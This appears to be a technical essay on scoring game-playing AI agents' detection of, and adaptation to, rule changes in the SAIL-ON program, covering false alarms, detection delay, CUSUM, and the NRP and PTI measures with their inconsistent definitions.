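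The clearest evidence comes from the 2021 competition, where each agent played ten trials without a change. But the organizers based the detection prize only on levels 1 to 3, so false alarms in those ten trials did not count toward it.

Without no-change trials, evaluators can mistake a lucky guess for a detection. Suppose an agent ignores the game and has a 2 percent chance of announcing a change at each instance. In trials with 15 normal instances followed by 100 changed ones, it would make its first announcement after the switch 64 percent of the time and get credit for detecting the change. It would raise a false alarm in 26 percent of these trials, which should make evaluators suspicious, but the guessing would be more obvious in no-change trials of the same length, where it would raise a false alarm 90 percent of the time.

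An agent could also go unnoticed by exploiting the timing of the switch. In the experiment by Pinto and colleagues, the switch came after 10 to 20 normal levels. An agent that always announced a change at level 21 would have been correct in every trial, with no false alarms and an average delay of about five levels if the switch points were evenly spread. The agents did not know the range, but a team might work it out over several rounds of testing. A no-change trial exposes this strategy because the agent still announces a change.

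No-change trials also show how an agent's performance would have developed if nothing had changed. An agent that keeps learning may improve over 100 normal games, and without this comparison evaluators might credit the improvement to its handling of the novelty. The trials also show whether a false alarm hurts the agent's performance, for example by leading a Monopoly agent to abandon a strategy that still works.

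### A protocol for a card game

In this hypothetical game, two players receive 13 cards each from a 52-card deck and play 13 tricks. They must follow suit if they can, spades are trumps, and the winner of a trick leads the next one. The agent plays against a fixed program. Each deal is one instance, and the task score is the share of tricks the agent wins.

1. **Prepare six hidden changes.** Hearts replace spades as trumps; twos beat aces; the tens leave the deck; the loser of a trick leads the next; a player who cannot follow suit must play a trump if possible; or the opponent starts leading its highest trumps first. Fix 320 random seeds, one per trial, before receiving the agent.
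2. **Train the agents.** The agent and the baseline agent each train on the same 10,000 normal deals. Save a copy of both.
3. **Check the reset.** Run the agent twice from its saved copy through the same 80 normal deals, using a separate seed that also fixes the agent's own random choices. Its moves must match.
4. **Schedule 240 trials with a change.** Use 40 trials for each change. Begin them with 20, 21, 22 and so on up to 59 normal deals, using each number once per change. Follow with 60 changed deals.
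5. **Add 80 trials with no change.** Make them 80 to 119 deals long, using each length twice, so that they match the other trials in length. Put all 320 trials in random order.
6. **Brief the agent.** Tell it that each trial contains either one change or none. Do not tell it the length of the trial, the switch point or the proportion of trials with a change.
7. **Play each deal once.** Allow the agent five seconds of computing time per deal, and show it every card played and the winner of each trick. After the deal, record its score and its probability of a change, from 0 to 1. The first probability above 0.5 counts as a report of change.
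8. **Reset after every trial.** Delete the running agent and restore the saved copy.
9. **Repeat all 320 trials in given detection.** Use the same seeds. Before each deal, tell the agent only whether the deal is normal or changed.
10. **Run the baseline agent through the 320 trials once.** Use the same seeds, and give it no information about changes.

The agent under test plays 63,680 deals in the scored trials and the baseline agent plays 31,840. If both use the full five seconds on every deal, the trials take about 133 hours on one machine, or a little over 13 hours on ten.

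## Scoring detection: false alarms, misses and delay

At each instance of a trial, the agent gives a probability that a change has occurred, and a probability above a threshold counts as a report of change. Suppose a Monopoly agent has a threshold of 0.5. Its probability stays near 0.1 for 40 normal games, climbs after a rule changes in game 41, and reaches 0.6 in game 44. The agent missed the change in games 41, 42 and 43, so its detection delay is 3. The evaluators score the agent by summarizing the records of many such trials in a few numbers.

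### Three measures

Pinto and colleagues sort trials by when the agent reports a change:

- The agent detects the change correctly if its first report comes after the switch point.
- It raises a false alarm if it reports a change before the switch point, whatever it does afterward.
- It misses the change if it never reports one.

If an agent plays N trials, detects the change correctly in C of them and raises a false alarm in F of them, the measures are:

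- CDT = C / N
- False-alarm share = F / N
- Average delay = (sum of the delays in the C correctly detected trials) / C

The delay in a trial is the number of changed instances before the one in which the agent first reports the change, so detection in the first changed instance has a delay of 0. The share of missed trials is 100 percent minus the sum of CDT and the false-alarm share.

The names of these measures vary between papers. Pinto and colleagues call the false-alarm share WDT, for wrongly detected trials, and the average delay IDN, for instances to detect novelty. Holder and colleagues call them FP, for false positives, and FN-CDT, for false negatives in correctly detected trials. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues list CDT in their Monopoly results as "novelty detection accuracy," although it differs from accuracy in the usual sense.

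Here is an example with ten trials:

| Trials | Outcome | Delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | False alarm | Not counted |
| 3 | Missed | Not counted |
| 4 to 10 | Correct detection | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 |

The agent detected the change correctly in seven trials, so CDT is 70 percent. The false-alarm share is 20 percent. The seven delays total 21 instances, an average of 3. One slow trial accounts for nearly half of the total, and four of the seven detections took two instances or fewer.

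CDT alone does not show whether an agent failed the other trials through false alarms or misses. Its designers might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms or lower it to reduce misses. The two errors can also have very different consequences. In the military scenario, a false alarm might make a jet abandon a safe mission, while a miss might send it within range of a missile. For that scenario, Chadwick and colleagues planned to use CDT, IDN and a mission score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for detecting the novelty and aborting, and 0 for a failure.

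### Why accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 mislead

Researchers often score a detector by checking its label for every instance. Accuracy is the share of all instances labeled correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of normal instances labeled normal and the share of changed instances labeled changed. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of instances labeled changed that had changed, and recall is the share of changed instances labeled changed.

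These measures can rank agents incorrectly when all the changed instances come at the end of a trial. The table shows four hypothetical agents in a trial with 15 normal instances followed by 100 changed ones. Each agent that reports a change keeps reporting it until the end.

| Agent's behavior | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correct detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports a change | 13% | 50% | Undefined | No |
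| Reports from instance 1 | 87% | 50% | 0.93 | No |
| Reports from instance 15, one too early | 99% | 97% | 0.995 | No |
| Reports after missing 50 changed instances | 57% | 75% | 0.67 | Yes |

The only agent that responded to the change has lower accuracy and F1 than an agent that reported a change from the beginning. Balanced accuracy corrects for the large number of changed instances, but two agents that detected nothing still score 50 percent on it, and the agent with the highest score raised a false alarm.

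An agent fails if it reports the change even one instance early. It has seen only normal instances at that point, so it is just lucky that the change comes next. Pinto and colleagues argue that every false alarm is equally bad, because an agent that reports too early cannot know how many normal instances remain.

### The Angry Birds results

Pinto and colleagues tested the measures on two agents, A and B, built to detect and respond to novelty in Angry Birds. Each agent played 50 trials for each of 18 novelties. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones. The paper gives detection results for ten of the 36 combinations of agent and novelty. These were chosen to show how the measures differ, so the results do not establish which agent was better overall. Eight of the ten are below.

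| Agent | Novelty | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | CDT | False-alarm share | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16% | 52% | 0% | 10% | None |
| B | 1 | 27% | 61% | 60% | 0% | 44.3 |
| B | 8 | 14% | 52% | 54% | 0% | 52.9 |
| A | 18 | 35% | 64% | 44% | 4% | 31.6 |
| B | 7 | 35% | 64% | 74% | 2% | 39.2 |
| A | 15 | 93% | 93% | 84% | 16% | 8.8 |
| B | 15 | 93% | 96% | 100% | 0% | 8.3 |
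| B | 14 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 4.3 |

The clearest comparison is on novelty 15, where both agents had an accuracy of 93 percent and an F1 of 0.96, but agent A raised a false alarm in eight of its 50 trials (16 percent) and agent B raised none in its 50. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though agent B's result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent.

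Accuracy also hid differences in how often the agents detected novelty. Agent A never correctly detected novelty 1, yet its accuracy there was slightly higher than agent B's on novelty 8, which agent B detected in more than half its trials. F1 was often unavailable. Agent B detected novelty 13 in 96 percent of trials, but Pinto and colleagues could not calculate its F1 because precision is undefined for a trial in which the agent reports nothing.

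The same results show a fault that CDT does not measure. On novelty 8, agent B's recall was only 4 percent, so it reported a change in about four of the 100 changed levels per trial. All those reports came from the 54 percent of trials in which it detected the change, so it made about seven in each. But about 47 levels remained, on average, when it made the first report, so it must often have reported the change and then gone back to treating the game as normal.

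CDT gives full credit for a single report after the switch. For agents that do not keep reporting a change, Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter count of "correctly and consistently detected trials." They attribute agent B's low accuracy on novelty 8 to an error in the measure, but part of it reflects the agent's failure to keep reporting the change, which the stricter count would also have shown.

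### Delay covers only the successes

The average delay leaves out every trial in which the agent missed the change. An agent that detects one easy change immediately and misses the other 49 has an average delay of 0. An agent that detects all 50 changes after five instances has an average delay of 5 and scores worse on this measure.

An agent's average delay can get worse when it detects more changes. Suppose the agent in the ten-trial example learns to detect the change it used to miss, but needs 43 instances to do so. Its CDT rises from 70 to 80 percent, while its average delay rises from 3 to 8. Pinto and colleagues recognize that it can be hard to compare an agent with a high CDT and a long delay to one with a low CDT and a short delay. They generally prefer the high CDT because the agent could become faster later.

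Public health researchers have the same problem when they test software that detects disease outbreaks. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* describes a remedy called "adjusted timeliness," which treats an undetected outbreak as one found after 28 days. Evaluators of AI agents could likewise assign a fixed delay to every missed trial. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but the penalty stops an agent from looking fast by missing the hard cases.

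Reporting the median delay avoids having to choose a penalty for misses. In the ten-trial example, eight trials had no false alarm. If the miss is ranked as slower than any detection, their delays in order are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and missed, so the median is 2.5. An agent that misses more than half of such trials has no median delay, which fairly describes its performance.

Measuring delay from the switch point is also a problem, because the agent may have nothing to detect yet. If evaluators change the rent on one Monopoly property, an agent that learns rents through play cannot notice until somebody lands there. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) instead measures delay from when the novelty first becomes observable. This keeps bad luck from counting as slow reasoning, but evaluators have to work out when each change becomes observable, which is harder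 in Monopoly than in a simple grid world.

An agent can also achieve a short delay by noticing that it is failing, without recognizing the novelty itself. *NovPhy* deliberately uses pairs of tasks in which the solution to the normal task no longer works after the change. The paper notes that this makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to check whether its usual solution still works. To test detection properly, it suggests separate trials in which the same solution works before and after the change.

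### Expected scores depend on trial length

Pinto and colleagues describe CDT and IDN as independent of trial length and of the number of normal and changed instances. Trial length does not appear in the formulas, but it affects the scores an agent is likely to get.

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at every normal instance. Its chance of getting through n normal instances without one is 0.99 to the power n:

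| Normal instances before the switch | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |

The agent is equally cautious in every row, but its best possible CDT falls from 90 percent to 37 percent. Evaluators therefore can't compare CDT between domains or rounds of testing whose normal runs differ in length.

Agent A's false-alarm rate of 16 percent on novelty 15 corresponds to a chance of about 1.2 percent of a false alarm at each normal level, assuming the same chance at every level and an average of 15 normal levels per trial. With 50 normal levels per trial, it would have raised a false alarm in about 44 percent of trials, so its CDT could not have exceeded 56 percent.

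The scores also depend on the length of the changed run. If the evaluators had stopped each trial in the ten-trial example after five changed instances, the detections with delays of 5 and 9 would have become misses. CDT would have dropped from 70 to 50 percent, but the average delay would have improved from 3 to 1.4.

Evaluators could correct for the length of the normal run by publishing a false-alarm rate per instance. *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001) similarly recommends measuring false alarms per unit of time for systems that watch for fraud or equipment faults. Evaluators would divide the number of trials with a false alarm by the total number of normal instances played across all trials, counting each trial through its first false alarm or, if it had none, up to the switch point. If eight of ten trials had 20 normal instances without a false alarm and the other two had false alarms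 at instances 8 and 12, the rate would be 2 in 180, or 1.1 percent.

### A timer could have scored 100 percent

An agent can score very well on detection without looking at the game. In the Angry Birds experiment, an agent that always reported a change at level 21 would have had a CDT of 100 percent and, if the switch points were evenly spread, an average delay of 5. Only one of the ten published results, agent B's on novelty 14, combines a CDT of 100 percent with a shorter delay.

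The designer of such an agent needs to know that every trial contains a change, and needs a rough upper limit on the length of the normal run. A designer who knew only that the switch always came within the first 50 levels could set the timer to level 51. The CDT would still be 100 percent, and the average delay would be 35, which is shorter than agent B's on novelties 1, 7 and 8.

Nothing in the results suggests that agents A and B did this. A timer would have the same average delay for every novelty, while agent B's average delay ranged from 4 to 53 levels.

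Evaluators can identify an agent that reports a change at a preset point, without detecting one, by running trials with no change. They can also check their records to see whether the agent's first report always comes at the same level.

Another defense is to make the change equally likely at every level, so that the agent cannot use elapsed time to predict when it is about to occur. If the chance were 1 in 15 at each level, starting with the first, a timer set to level 21 would raise a false alarm in 23 percent of trials. Setting it to level 61 would reduce that share to 1.5 percent but raise the average delay to about 47 levels. Some normal runs would be very long, so evaluators would need to cap them and treat trials that reach the cap as having no change.

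Evaluators should also find out how well blind guessing scores in their own design. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting in northwestern Ethiopia* tested random alarm generators alongside other methods on 30 malaria events in 2019. A generator with a 20 percent chance of raising an alarm each week caught 90 percent of the events, the same share as one of the established algorithms, but it raised 233 alarms to the algorithm's 146. Evaluators of AI agents could calculate the scores of a timer and a random guesser from the schedule of switch points, without playing any levels.

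### How standard change detection compares

Statisticians had studied this problem for decades before SAIL-ON. A factory inspector measuring parts from a machine wants to know quickly when the machine goes out of adjustment, without stopping production over ordinary variation. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the field to industrial quality control and describes its general aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms.

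A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence for a change. For each observation, the detector divides the probability of that observation after the change by its probability before the change, then adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

For example, suppose a die may have switched from fair to loaded, and the loaded die shows a six half the time and each other number 10 percent of the time. A six is three times as probable with the loaded die, so it adds 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, to the total. Any other number subtracts 0.51. If the rolls are 6, 2, 6, 6, 4, 6, the total goes from 1.10 to 0.59, 1.69, 2.79, 2.27 and 3.37. With a threshold of 3, the detector raises an alarm at the sixth roll.

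Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the average of a noisy signal rises slightly at observation 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

The theory also gives the shortest average delay any detector could achieve. When false alarms are rare, this is roughly the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the average evidence per observation after the change. For the die above, with one false alarm per 1,000 rolls, the formula gives about 24 rolls. A slightly loaded die takes longer to detect because each roll provides less evidence. The formula assumes that the detector knows the probabilities before and after the change, which a SAIL-ON agent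 would not. It still helps in interpreting an average delay, because 50 rolls would be slow for the heavily loaded die but could be good for a slightly loaded one.

SAIL-ON's measures have close counterparts in this theory. When the switch point is random, Veeravalli and Banerjee measure false alarms by the probability of an alarm before the switch. SAIL-ON's false-alarm share estimates this probability for a given schedule of switch points. When the switch point is unknown but not random, statisticians use the average time to a false alarm in a sequence that never changes.

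The delay measure closest to IDN is the statistician Moshe Pollak's, which averages the delay over sequences where no alarm came before the change. Pollak then takes the worst result over all possible switch points, whereas IDN averages over those in the test. The best possible detector by his standard is difficult to find, and *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the exact solution for a fixed false-alarm limit as unresolved in general until then. Evaluators can use the idea more simply by publishing the delay separately for early and late switch points, which would reveal an agent that detects a change quickly after ten normal games but slowly after 50.

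Pinto and colleagues rejected CUSUM because it "considers mean shifts," while their evaluation uses the agent's own threshold. This objection is weak because CUSUM can detect any change between two known distributions, as the die example shows. CUSUM is also a detection method rather than a scoring method, so an agent could use it internally and the evaluators could score that agent with CDT.

Pinto and colleagues also considered the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which plots the average time to detection against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. They set it aside because they cared whether a trial contained a false alarm, not how often false alarms occurred. That choice makes sense for a trial with a single change, in which the first report determines the result. It is less suitable for predicting how an agent would perform in use, where the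 agent might run for thousands of normal instances before anything changes.

Without a curve, evaluators also cannot tell a poor detector from a badly chosen threshold. Agent A might have matched agent B on novelty 15 if its designers had set a higher threshold. In *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River*, researchers avoided this problem by adjusting each algorithm until all had about the same false-alarm rate, then comparing how many outbreaks each detected and how soon.

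SAIL-ON's evaluators could have done the same because they recorded a probability at every instance. The program's image and video software already calculated detection scores at nine thresholds, from 0.175 to 0.9, according to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics*.

Pinto and colleagues also object that research on data streams usually involves many gradual changes and no separate trials. When one stream contains many changes, it can be unclear which one a late alarm refers to. This is a good reason not to borrow scores from that research, but it does not apply to quickest change detection. The basic problem in that field is detecting a single abrupt change, and results are averaged over repeated sequences, just as SAIL-ON averages over trials.

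CDT and average delay are easy to calculate and do not require knowing the probabilities before and after a change, which would be hard to specify for a game like Angry Birds. Evaluators could have kept those advantages and added a false-alarm rate per instance and a curve over several thresholds with almost no extra work.

### Different definitions in the program's software

Two agents' scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same definitions, and SAIL-ON's public software and papers differ on several points.

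| Source | Can a trial with an early false alarm count as correct? | What the delay counts | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | No | Changed instances before the first report | 0 |
| *NovPhy* | No | The same, plus the instance with the report | 1 |
| DARPA SAIL-ON, metrics documentation | Yes | All changed instances that the agent labels normal | 0 |
| DARPA SAIL-ON, source code | The delay function does not check | Changed instances up to and including the first report | 1 |

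The formula in DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation counts a trial as correctly detected if the agent reports a change after the switch, even if it also raised a false alarm during the normal instances before it. In the ten-trial example, the two trials with false alarms would also count as correct if the agent reported a change again after the switch. CDT would then be 90 percent instead of 70 percent, even with a false-alarm share of 20 percent.

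The documentation also counts every changed instance that the agent labels normal, even those after the first detection. This makes no difference for an agent that keeps reporting the change, but for agent B on novelty 8 it would raise the average from 53 levels to about 93.

The source code has a more serious problem. Its delay function searches for the first changed instance at which the agent's probability reaches the threshold. If there is none, it returns 1, the same value it returns for an immediate detection. An agent that never reports anything would therefore get the best possible delay unless the evaluators removed its missed trials first.

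The program's papers consistently use the stricter definition of CDT. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues state that the Monopoly evaluators required a correct detection "without a false positive before the novelty was added," and Holder and colleagues specify that the agent must detect the novelty only after its introduction. Anyone who recalculates scores with the public software should add that condition and remove missed trials from the average delay. They should also correct for the one-instance difference between the delay scales, which matters most for the fastest agents.

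## Scoring task performance after the change

An agent can detect a change and still fail at its task. In the Angry Birds experiment by Pinto and colleagues, agent A correctly detected novelty 15 in 84 percent of its trials but scored almost nothing on the changed levels. SAIL-ON's evaluators therefore scored task performance separately from detection, using a measure suited to the domain, such as the share of games won or images classified correctly.

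The evaluators compared the agent's score with that of the baseline agent because a raw score is hard to interpret by itself. An agent that wins 60 percent of its games after a rule change may have coped well with a severe change or badly with a mild one.

### Two comparisons with the baseline agent

Holder and colleagues give two formulas:

- Novelty reaction performance (NRP) = agent's score after the change / baseline agent's score before the change
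- Performance task improvement (PTI) = agent's score after the change / (agent's score after the change + baseline agent's score after the change)

Suppose the baseline agent wins 80 percent of its games before a change and 40 percent after it, while the agent under test wins 60 percent after it. The tested agent's NRP is 60/80, or 0.75. An NRP of 1 would mean that it does as well after the change as the baseline agent did before it. Its PTI is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.60. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that the two agents do equally well after the change.

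Each formula has versions for different parts of the changed run:

| Score | Full name | Changed instances covered |
|---|---|---|
| ONRP | Overall NRP | All |
| INRP | Initial NRP | First 10% |
| OPTI | Overall PTI | All |
| IPTI | Initial PTI | First 10% |
| APTI | Asymptotic PTI | Last 10% |

"Asymptotic" refers to the level at which an agent's performance settles. Pinto and colleagues use the name ANRP, for asymptotic novelty reaction performance, for what Holder and colleagues call APTI. They also define a double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), which compares the agent with itself:

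- DNRP = agent's final score / (agent's initial score + agent's final score)

A DNRP above 0.5 means that the agent did better at the end of the changed run than at the start.

### Separating improvement from a good start

Suppose a second agent wins 30 percent of its games just after the same change and improves at an even pace to 75 percent by the end. It wins about 52.5 percent of the changed games overall. The table compares it with an agent that wins 60 percent throughout. The last column shows the scores the baseline agent would get if the evaluators tested it against itself.

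| Score | Steady agent (60%) | Improving agent (30% to 75%) | Baseline agent (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONRP | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| INRP | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| OPTI | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| IPTI | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| APTI | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| DNRP | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The improving agent has lower overall scores but a higher final score. Its overall scores also depend on when the evaluators stop the trial. If the changed run were twice as long and the agent stayed at 75 percent for the second half, its ONRP would rise to 0.80 and exceed the steady agent's.

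The improving agent's initial PTI of 0.43 shows it started out worse than a program that ignores the change. It may have lost games while experimenting, or its normal strategy may have relied more heavily on the rule that changed.

The steady agent's scores are harder to explain. A DNRP of 0.50 could come from an agent that never adapted or from one that worked out the new rule in the first two or three games. If the changed run has 100 games, the initial score covers the first ten, so it is hard to tell very fast adaptation from none.

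None of these scores uses the agent's own performance before the change. If the steady agent won 60 percent of its games before the change, it lost nothing, so it is robust but weaker than the baseline agent at the normal game. If it used to win 90 percent, it lost a third of its wins and never recovered them. All six of its scores would be the same in either case. Holder and colleagues expect that, before the change, the agent will do at least as well as the baseline agent, but none of their metrics tests this.

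*NovelGym* (2024), a software platform for testing agents on novelty, fills this gap with a measure called novelty impact. Novelty impact is the agent's success rate before the change minus its success rate immediately afterward. The result would be 0 points for the robust version of the steady agent and 30 points for the other.

The Monopoly results show why the score before the change matters. The agent built by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues won 76 percent of its games before any change and 71 percent after easy novelties involving new classes of object or action. The best competitor won 64 percent before and 58 percent after. If the competitor was the same team's agent in both cases, each agent lost five or six points, and nearly all of the 13-point lead after the change already existed in the normal game, so it is little evidence of better adaptation.

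Another limitation of DNRP is that it includes no comparison with another agent. If the last ten levels of a trial happen to be easier than the first ten, any agent's DNRP will rise. Evaluators can check for this by calculating the baseline agent's DNRP on the same levels.

### Bonus, hazard and neutral novelties

A change can make a task easier or harder for everyone. Pinto and colleagues classify novelties by comparing the performance the best agents can achieve after the change with the baseline agent's performance before it:

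- For a bonus novelty, the best achievable performance is higher.
- For a hazard novelty, it is lower.
- For a neutral novelty, it is about the same.

NRP scores cannot be compared across different categories of novelty. Suppose the baseline agent normally solves 80 percent of Angry Birds levels. In one changed version, only 24 percent of levels have any solution, so a perfect agent gets an NRP of 0.30. In another, the blocks collapse when touched, and the baseline agent solves 96 percent of levels without detecting the change, so its NRP is 1.20, four times that of the perfect agent.

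NRP can still rank agents that face the same novelty because their scores all have the same denominator. But an agent's average NRP over several novelties depends on how many are bonuses and how many are hazards, so it could rise from one round of testing to the next just because the evaluators chose more favorable changes.

PTI avoids much of this problem because both agents play under the changed conditions. If the baseline agent solves 8 percent of the levels in the harsh version, the perfect agent has a PTI of 0.75. In the generous version, the baseline agent gets a PTI of 0.50 when scored against itself.

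A novelty's category depends on the choice of baseline agent. Suppose a change lowers the best achievable win rate from 95 to 90 percent, making the game slightly harder. The definition makes this change a bonus novelty if the baseline agent won 80 percent of games beforehand, but a hazard if a stronger baseline agent won 95 percent.

### The Angry Birds performance results

Pinto and colleagues also published eight sets of performance scores for the two agents whose detection scores appear in the previous section. They measured performance by the points scored in each level and used the first and last ten of the 100 changed levels for the initial and final scores. They calculated NRP as a share, agent / (baseline + agent), so a score of 0.5 on any of the three measures means the agent equalled the baseline.

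| Agent | Novelty | Category | NRP | ANRP (final PTI) | DNRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | Bonus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| A | 4 | Bonus | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B | 14 | Bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 18 | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| A | 15 | Hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 15 | Hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

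Agent B's results on novelty 15 show how much NRP and PTI can differ. Its NRP of 0.12 means that it scored about 14 percent as many points as the baseline did before the change. Its ANRP of 0.74 means that it scored nearly three times as many as the baseline did after the change. The baseline must therefore have fallen to roughly 5 percent of its former score. These conversions are approximate because the published figures are averages over 50 trials.

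Pinto and colleagues conclude that agent B adapted to novelty 15, but the detection results give reason to doubt this. Agent B took 8.3 levels on average to report the change, so most of the first ten levels had usually passed by then. If its success had depended on detecting the change, its score should have risen after those ten levels and pushed its DNRP above 0.50. Its ordinary way of playing may have suited the changed levels better than the baseline's did. It may also have adjusted before it was confident enough to report a change.

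Novelty 14 was classed as a bonus, yet the baseline did much worse after it. Judging from agent B's scores, the baseline lost about half its points, while agent B scored nearly as many as the baseline had before the change. This can happen because a novelty's category depends on what the best agents can achieve. A change may create an opportunity that existing programs cannot use, or miss because they keep playing the old way.

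On novelty 2, agent A did slightly worse than the baseline on the same levels, with an ANRP of 0.49. Its NRP of 0.52 looks like a small success only because the task was easier.

Detecting a novelty did not always lead to better play. Agent B detected novelty 1 in most trials, usually with dozens of levels left to adapt, but on average its final performance was equal to the baseline's and no better than its own at the start.

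The table shows a clear improvement during the trial only for agent A on novelty 4. The agent's DNRP of 0.53 means it scored about 13 percent more at the end than at the start, which brought it level with the baseline. Pinto and colleagues report that this DNRP was significantly above 0.50 at the 5 percent level. However, the experiment had 36 combinations of agent and novelty. If the researchers tested all of them this way, they could expect about two significant results by chance, even if neither agent ever improved.

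### Published definitions that do not match

SAIL-ON's papers and software use the same names for different calculations. The table shows how four sources calculate NRP and the final PTI.

| Source | NRP | Final PTI | Final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder and colleagues | Ratio, over all changed instances (ONRP) | Share (APTI) | Last 10% of changed instances |
| Pinto and colleagues | Share, over all changed instances | Share (ANRP) | Adjustable; last 10 of 100 in the experiment |
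| DARPA SAIL-ON, metrics documentation | Ratio, over the final stretch | Ratio (APTI) | Last 100 instances |
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | Ratio, over all games after the change | Not used | Not used |

If the improving agent in the earlier example averaged 75 percent in its final stretch, its NRP would be 0.66 according to Holder and colleagues, 0.40 according to Pinto and colleagues, and 0.94 according to the software documentation. Its final PTI would be 0.65 as a share and 1.88 as a ratio. A reader who mistook the 0.65 for a ratio would conclude that the agent did a third worse than the baseline agent, when it did almost twice as well.

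DARPA SAIL-ON's *Metric API*, a reference for the program's scoring functions, lists the start of the final stretch as a setting that the user supplies, so even two users of the program's software could measure performance over different stretches.

For a single trial, a ratio can be converted into a share by dividing it by one plus itself, so 1.5 becomes 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. The same formula does not convert an average ratio over several trials into the average share. Suppose an agent wins 20 percent of its games in one trial and 80 percent in another, while the baseline agent wins 80 percent and then 20 percent. The shares are 0.20 and 0.80, which average 0.50, as they should for two equally good agents. The ratios are 0.25 and 4, which average 2.13. This average makes the agent seem more than twice as good as the baseline agent, but swapping the two would make the baseline agent seem better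 by the same amount.

The choice of formula can therefore reverse a ranking. An agent that wins 60 percent against the baseline agent's 40 percent in both trials has an average ratio of 1.5 and an average share of 0.60. It ranks above the erratic agent on average share but below it on average ratio. A reader cannot correct for this without the results of each trial, so scores from papers that use different formulas are not comparable.

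*NovPhy*, later work on Angry Birds from the same research group as the 2022 experiment, uses two measures instead of ratios. One is the agent's pass rate at the end of the changed run, and the other is the area under its pass-rate curve, which amounts to an average over the run. Both range from 0 to 1 and are easier to compare between papers than ratios, but they do not show whether the changed task was hard.

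### Scores that break the formulas

The formulas assume that scores are positive and that zero means no success at all. Here is what happens to PTI when those assumptions fail:

| Agent's score after the change | Baseline agent's score after the change | PTI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 points | −5 points | 2.00 |
| −20 points | −10 points | 0.67 |
| 10 points | −10 points | Undefined |

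If the baseline agent scores zero, PTI is the same for an agent that nearly always fails as for one that nearly always succeeds. When scores are negative, an agent that loses twice as many points as the baseline agent appears to do better. NRP has similar problems, though the baseline agent is less likely to score zero before the change because evaluators choose one that is already good at the task.

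Zeros can arise by chance when the final stretch is short. Suppose the agent and the baseline agent each solve 10 percent of the changed levels. In a stretch of ten levels, the baseline agent has a 35 percent chance of solving none, and the agent then gets a PTI of 1 if it solves even one.

When both agents score zero, the formula gives 0/0. Pinto and colleagues count such trials as 0 on the grounds that there was no performance. This is reasonable for an agent whose performance has collapsed, but it lowers the average when the task is very hard. In this example, both agents would fail all ten levels in 12 percent of trials, so the agent's average PTI would be 0.44 even though both agents are equally good. Evaluators could count these trials as 0.5, or pool the scores from all trials before dividing.

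Points without a natural zero are also a problem. If one agent earns 60 points and the other 40, PTI is 0.60. If the game's designer gives every player 100 free points, the same play gives 160/(160 + 140), or 0.53. When scores are unbounded, a few very high-scoring levels can also dominate an agent's average.

A poorly designed score can make inaction look like adaptation. Chadwick and colleagues planned to use NRP, ANRP and DNRP in their military scenario. In that scenario, a pilot agent gets 0.5 out of 1 if the target survives but no friendly forces are lost. An agent that turned back after every takeoff would seem to qualify for 0.5. If a change in missile range made the baseline agent fail every mission, this agent would have a PTI of 1.

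Chadwick and colleagues also treat a win as evidence that the agent detected and characterized the novelty, although a robust agent could win without detecting it.

### Choosing the baseline agent

All NRP and PTI scores depend on the baseline agent, and a weak baseline agent raises every agent's scores. An agent that wins 60 percent of its games after a change has a PTI of 0.60 if the baseline agent wins 40 percent, and 0.86 if the baseline agent wins 10 percent.

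For a single novelty, using a weak baseline agent does not change the ranking of agents, but it makes their scores more alike. Agents that win 60 and 90 percent of their games have PTIs of 0.86 and 0.90 when compared with the weak baseline agent, and 0.50 and 0.60 when compared with one that wins 60 percent.

DARPA required each domain to have an existing AI solution, which ensured that the baseline agent was competent at the normal task. The baseline could still be unusually brittle, however. Suppose two candidate baselines both win 80 percent of their games before a change, but afterward one wins 40 percent and the other 70 percent. An agent that wins 60 percent after the change has an NRP of 0.75 with either baseline, but its PTI is 0.60 with the brittle one and 0.46 with the other.

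Angry Birds had no clear best agent, so Pinto and colleagues used the average score of three programs that had entered an annual competition: Data Lab, Naïve and Eagle's Wing. An average is less sensitive to one program's quirks, but it sets a lower standard than the best of the three. If the programs solved 60, 30 and 30 percent of the changed levels, their average would be 40 percent, and an agent that solved 50 percent would have a PTI of 0.56 even though one of the three programs did better.

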